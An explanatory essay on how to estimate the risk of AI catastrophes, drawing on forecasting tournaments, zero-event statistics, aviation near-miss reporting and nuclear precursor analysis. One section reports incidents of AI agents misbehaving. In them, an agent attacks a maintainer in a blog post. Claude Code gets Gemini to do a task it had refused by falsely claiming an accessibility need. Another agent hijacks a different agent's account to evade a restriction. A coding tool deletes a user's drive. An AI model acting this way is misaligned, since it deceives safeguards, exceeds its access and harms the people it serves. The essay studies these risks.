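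The tournament's organisers also examined whether the most accurate forecasters were more worried about extinction, hoping to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

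The study could have missed a weak relationship between forecasting skill and worry about AI, so its result isn't evidence that the worried and the unworried are equally right. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15, and 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill. Many of the questions were also about subjects other than AI, such as the price of hydrogen. Even a strong relationship wouldn't show whether skill at predicting test scores two years ahead carries over to predicting an unprecedented catastrophe decades away.

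More tournament questions will be settled in 2030, but they will do little to show whose forecasts of the largest risks were most accurate. Suppose one participant gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by then and another gave 0.01%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores will be about 0.00001 and 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though one participant thought the catastrophe was 35 times as likely as the other did.

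### Forecasts of harm

Harms that happen every year would be a better test of expert forecasts. The panel's May and June 2026 survey included one, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. Those losses were almost $21 billion in 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

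The FBI's total has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, and another year at that rate would bring it to around $27 billion. We would learn little about the experts from a result near that figure, because extending the trend would have predicted it just as well. The two forecasts also depend on how fast AI progresses until 2030, so nobody can properly score either when the 2026 figure comes out. The FBI's total also includes crimes that didn't involve AI and excludes losses that victims never reported.

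By 2031 the two forecasts are much further apart, at $46 billion and $70 billion, so the result should be more informative. The panel's other main harm question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, runs until 2050. Such an event could settle it much sooner, but someone would have to decide whether AI caused it.

The panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This came close to meeting the question's terms, but the institute didn't count it because Anthropic had already released the models.

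## What can past incidents say about catastrophes that have not happened?

Nobody can properly score a forecast of an AI catastrophe before its deadline, but every year without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Smaller incidents may be more informative about the risk if they have the same causes as a catastrophe would.

### What a clean record rules out

In the four years since ChatGPT came out, no AI disaster has killed a million people. If such disasters occur at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* years without such a disaster is therefore about 3/*n*.

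After four years without a disaster, the upper limit is 0.75 disasters a year, which would mean a 53% chance of at least one in the next 12 months. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so the record rules out very few people's estimates.

Doctors use the same rule for operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember that a complication they have never seen in *n* patients could still have a risk of up to 3/*n*. After 100 clean operations, that is 3%. (For patients, the formula is an approximation that needs *n* to be above 30, but for a constant yearly rate it works for any number of years.)

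*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A million deaths would be hard to miss, although if an engineered virus caused them, investigators might never discover that AI had helped design it. The bigger problem is that four years is a short time, and for most of it AI systems could do much less than they can now.

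### Two forecasts of the same event

The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years, and the highest tournament forecast was 0.35%. These figures were for catastrophes of very different sizes, but suppose they were forecasts of the same event. At a constant rate, the higher forecast implies 0.0484 catastrophes a year and the lower one 0.0007. Each year without a catastrophe would then multiply the odds in favour of the lower forecast by e^(0.0484 − 0.0007), or about 1.05.

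| Clean years | Odds in favour of the lower view | Probability of the lower view for someone who started at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| 20 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 63 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

So five years without a catastrophe should barely change anyone's mind, and it would take about 63 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower view. A catastrophe within the five years would favour the higher view by 61 to 1.

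This argument arose in computer security long before it did in AI. Geer (2015) describes how the public might respond to warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" by saying that if one were so likely, it would have happened by now, and that every day without one makes it less likely. The absence of an attack is evidence that one is less likely, but in this example that evidence is worth only about 5% a year.

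Constant rates aren't realistic for AI, because it changes so quickly. If the danger has doubled every year, four years without a disaster put the upper limit on this year's rate at 1.6 disasters a year, and next year's at 3.2. Doubling would also make the early years less informative about the two forecasts. Most of the 21.5% probability would fall near the end of the five years, so a first year without a disaster would shift the odds toward the lower forecast by less than 1%. Better safeguards could also make the rate fall, and the past record would then overstate the current danger.

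With so little data, the answer depends mainly on what you believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that starting assumptions meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, after four years without a disaster, two standard neutral assumptions give best estimates of 0.25 and 0.125 disasters a year. Someone who started with an average estimate of 0.05, but was very uncertain about it, might lower it only to about 0.042. The paper recommends using all the available information to form the starting estimate. For AI catastrophes, most of that information has to come from sources other than past catastrophes.

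### Near misses and minor accidents

In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. Two years later, NASA began collecting confidential reports of such near misses. It removes the names before sharing the reports, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report their own unintentional violations.

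*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at which 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes. Some participants saw NASA's system as a model for AI, because companies might tell a neutral body things they would hesitate to tell a regulator.

Lesser events are useful partly because there are more of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026), airliners had 551 accidents from 2020 to 2024, of which 59 were fatal, or about eight non-fatal accidents for each fatal one. Near misses are presumably much more common.

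In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded from this ratio that preventing minor accidents would prevent a proportionate number of major ones.

Critics object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Better gloves, for example, will prevent cut fingers but not gas explosions. BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its American refineries were safe, until an explosion in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005. One response is to focus on minor events that could have been much worse. *Safety performance indicators* (2026), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, includes a separate volume of company reports on such "high potential" events.

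The same objection applies to AI. A ratio of scams to biological attacks would not be much use, because an incident is only informative about a catastrophe if the two share causes.

### How nuclear regulators use precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more rigorous method. Since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, it has searched plants' incident reports for precursors, events that could be part of a chain leading to reactor core damage.

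Analysts start with an event tree, which begins with a problem, such as a loss of the water that cools the reactor, and branches according to whether each safety system works. When something goes wrong at a real plant, they mark the systems that failed and calculate the probability that the rest would have failed too. The event generally counts as a precursor if the resulting probability of core damage is at least one in a million.

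One of the worst cases in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985. The plant lost its main water supply to the steam generators, and operators then mistakenly cut off the emergency supply. A relief valve also failed to close properly. The operators restored the emergency water in time, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at one in 100.

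This method can also show when a simple count is misleading. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that analysts found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 0.0023 severe core-damage accidents per reactor per year. For 1980 and 1981, they found 58 precursors, almost twice as many per year, but their estimated accident rate fell to 0.00016 because the events were less serious.

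The first estimate may have been too high. If that rate had continued with 100 reactors, the US would have had around ten more core-damage accidents since Three Mile Island. It has had none at commercial plants, though the safety improvements that followed the accident may be much of the reason.

A more recent report, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. AI incident databases have no comparable risk estimates, so they can't show which of their thousands of records came closest to disaster.

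The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two advantages that AI researchers lack. Plants must report safety failures by law, and resident inspectors at every plant would notice if one went unreported, so Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". The NRC also has detailed models of how reactors fail. Sattison adds that if an important event doesn't fit the models, they may be incomplete.

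### The search for scheming AI

The closest thing to a precursor search for AI looks for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. Laboratory tests have produced such behaviour, but critics say the tests are artificial. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for it in ordinary use. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

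| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a better model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence of disobedient or covert behaviour and an innocent explanation was less likely, but the evidence had some weakness or the offence was minor. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. Disobedience or secrecy alone was enough for an incident to count, so the researchers call these incidents "scheming-related" rather than scheming.

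In the incident that scored 8, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software package. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, Claude Code asked Google's Gemini to transcribe a video. After Gemini refused, Claude Code rewrote the request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

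On 52 test posts, the language model that did the scoring agreed with the human reviewers' consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 between the two reviewers. But 52 posts are too few to test a search for something so rare. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, it could still wrongly accept up to 6% of irrelevant posts, by the rule of three. Accepting just 0.2% of them would account for about 370 of the 895.

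Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Possibly relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. A constant error rate can't explain the rise in incidents, because false alarms would have risen only as much as possibly relevant posts did. Growing interest in the subject doesn't seem to fully explain it either.

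The rise still doesn't show that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. Companies released several new models and tools for agents during those five months, so people may have given agents more to do. Users may also have got better at posting convincing evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how often models could have schemed but didn't.

They also expect their sample to be biased. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and employees often can't publish what happens on company systems. Screenshots can be fake, but many users never notice or report odd behaviour, so the true number of incidents is probably much higher.

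### Are these cases precursors?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their incidents to near misses in aviation. The comparison is reasonable if the tendencies behind these incidents could cause a catastrophe when AI systems have more power, but many of the incidents may have been ordinary mistakes. One coding tool, asked to clear a cache, deleted everything on the user's drive. That could be a precursor of an accident at a hospital or power station, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will deceive people. The researchers accept that the most harmful incidents they found may be better explained by incompetence than by scheming.

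A better candidate is the case of an agent that lost its access to the messaging service Discord and took over another agent's account to keep posting. Many scenarios for losing control of AI also involve a system getting around an attempt to restrict it. To treat this case as a precursor in the NRC's sense, investigators would need logs showing that the agent knew about the restriction and deliberately evaded it. They would also have to work out which defences could stop a similar agent in a more dangerous setting, and how likely those defences are to fail.

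Reproducing the behaviour in a laboratory would help to distinguish a stable tendency from a fluke, as would comparing successive models. If incidents like these happen because models misunderstand instructions, they should become rarer as models improve, after adjusting for how much the models are used and how difficult their tasks are. If more capable models evade restrictions just as often, that explanation becomes less plausible.

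### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Precursor analysis needs a model of how a catastrophe would happen. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a very simple one:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The formula separates preventing failures from catching them in time. A trading firm, for example, can test its software more thoroughly to prevent failures, or install a switch to stop the software when it fails.

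Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a software error. They assume a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of $500 million, and calculate that the chance of a failure was about 98%. But this treats the loss that occurred as the average loss. The same loss could have occurred if the chance of failure had been 1%. Neither a single disaster nor a short record without one is enough to show how likely a disaster is.

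The models that Jackson and colleagues review have more steps. One approach takes the number of attempts at something harmful, the probability that each stage succeeds, and the damage if they all do. Researchers then estimate how much AI changes each part. Here is an example with invented numbers for AI-assisted attacks on a power grid:

| Step | Estimate | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
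| Serious attempts | 50 a year | Intelligence on attackers, AI companies' records of misuse |
| Attackers enter the company's network | 20% | Trials comparing people with and without AI |
| They reach the control systems | 10% | Tests on simulated networks |
| The attack does over $100 billion of damage | 1% | Engineering models, expert judgement |

Multiplying these gives 0.01 catastrophes a year, or about a 5% chance over five years. If the last figure were 0.1%, the five-year chance would be 0.5%. So good trials of the middle steps could still leave experts disagreeing tenfold about the total. The trials would be worthwhile anyway, because two experts who agreed about the other steps could see that they disagreed only about the damage.

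Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues think they rarely are, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an attack has three independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success on average, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. But if weak and strong AI models are equally common, and each step succeeds 2% of the time with a weak model and 38% with a strong one, the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, which is one argument for keeping risk models simple.

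*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities, so using it for every step can make the final estimate far too high. If each of three steps has never occurred in 100 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 3% for each, although a reasonable best guess might be 1%. Multiplying the upper limits gives a combined probability 27 times as high as multiplying the best guesses.

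Overlooked scenarios have the opposite effect, making the estimated total too low. Workshop participants thought that many current models cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, and so give something like a lower limit on risk. The gaps are especially hard to fill for loss of control, because there are no historical cases to suggest what is missing.

### The case for and against expert judgement

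Experts can use evidence that an incident count leaves out. If a trial shows that a new model lets beginners do the work of skilled hackers, an expert can raise their estimate of the risk without waiting for an attack. Experts can also reason about causes, such as whether a defence that stopped last year's model would stop this year's. Four years without a catastrophe is such weak evidence about the rate of catastrophes that it could be reasonable to give more weight to even a rough causal argument.

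The strongest objection is that experts get no feedback to correct their estimates of catastrophic risk. Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of mistakes, but an expert whose estimate is 60 times too high or too low could work for a whole career without finding out. Jackson and colleagues also note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without any data to calibrate on. Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons to make these estimates, and the workshop did not settle whether skilled general forecasters could make them instead.

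Some researchers use language models to simulate experts, which is much cheaper than surveying real ones. But this is somewhat circular, since the estimates come from the kind of technology whose risks they are meant to measure. The simulated experts' estimates for catastrophes would also be just as hard to check as those of real experts.

Dividing catastrophes into steps could provide some of the missing feedback. Before a trial of how much AI helps beginners break into networks, its organisers could ask experts to predict the result, then score the predictions a few months later. Experts who predicted well would deserve more trust on that step, though not necessarily on how often a break-in would cause $100 billion of damage.
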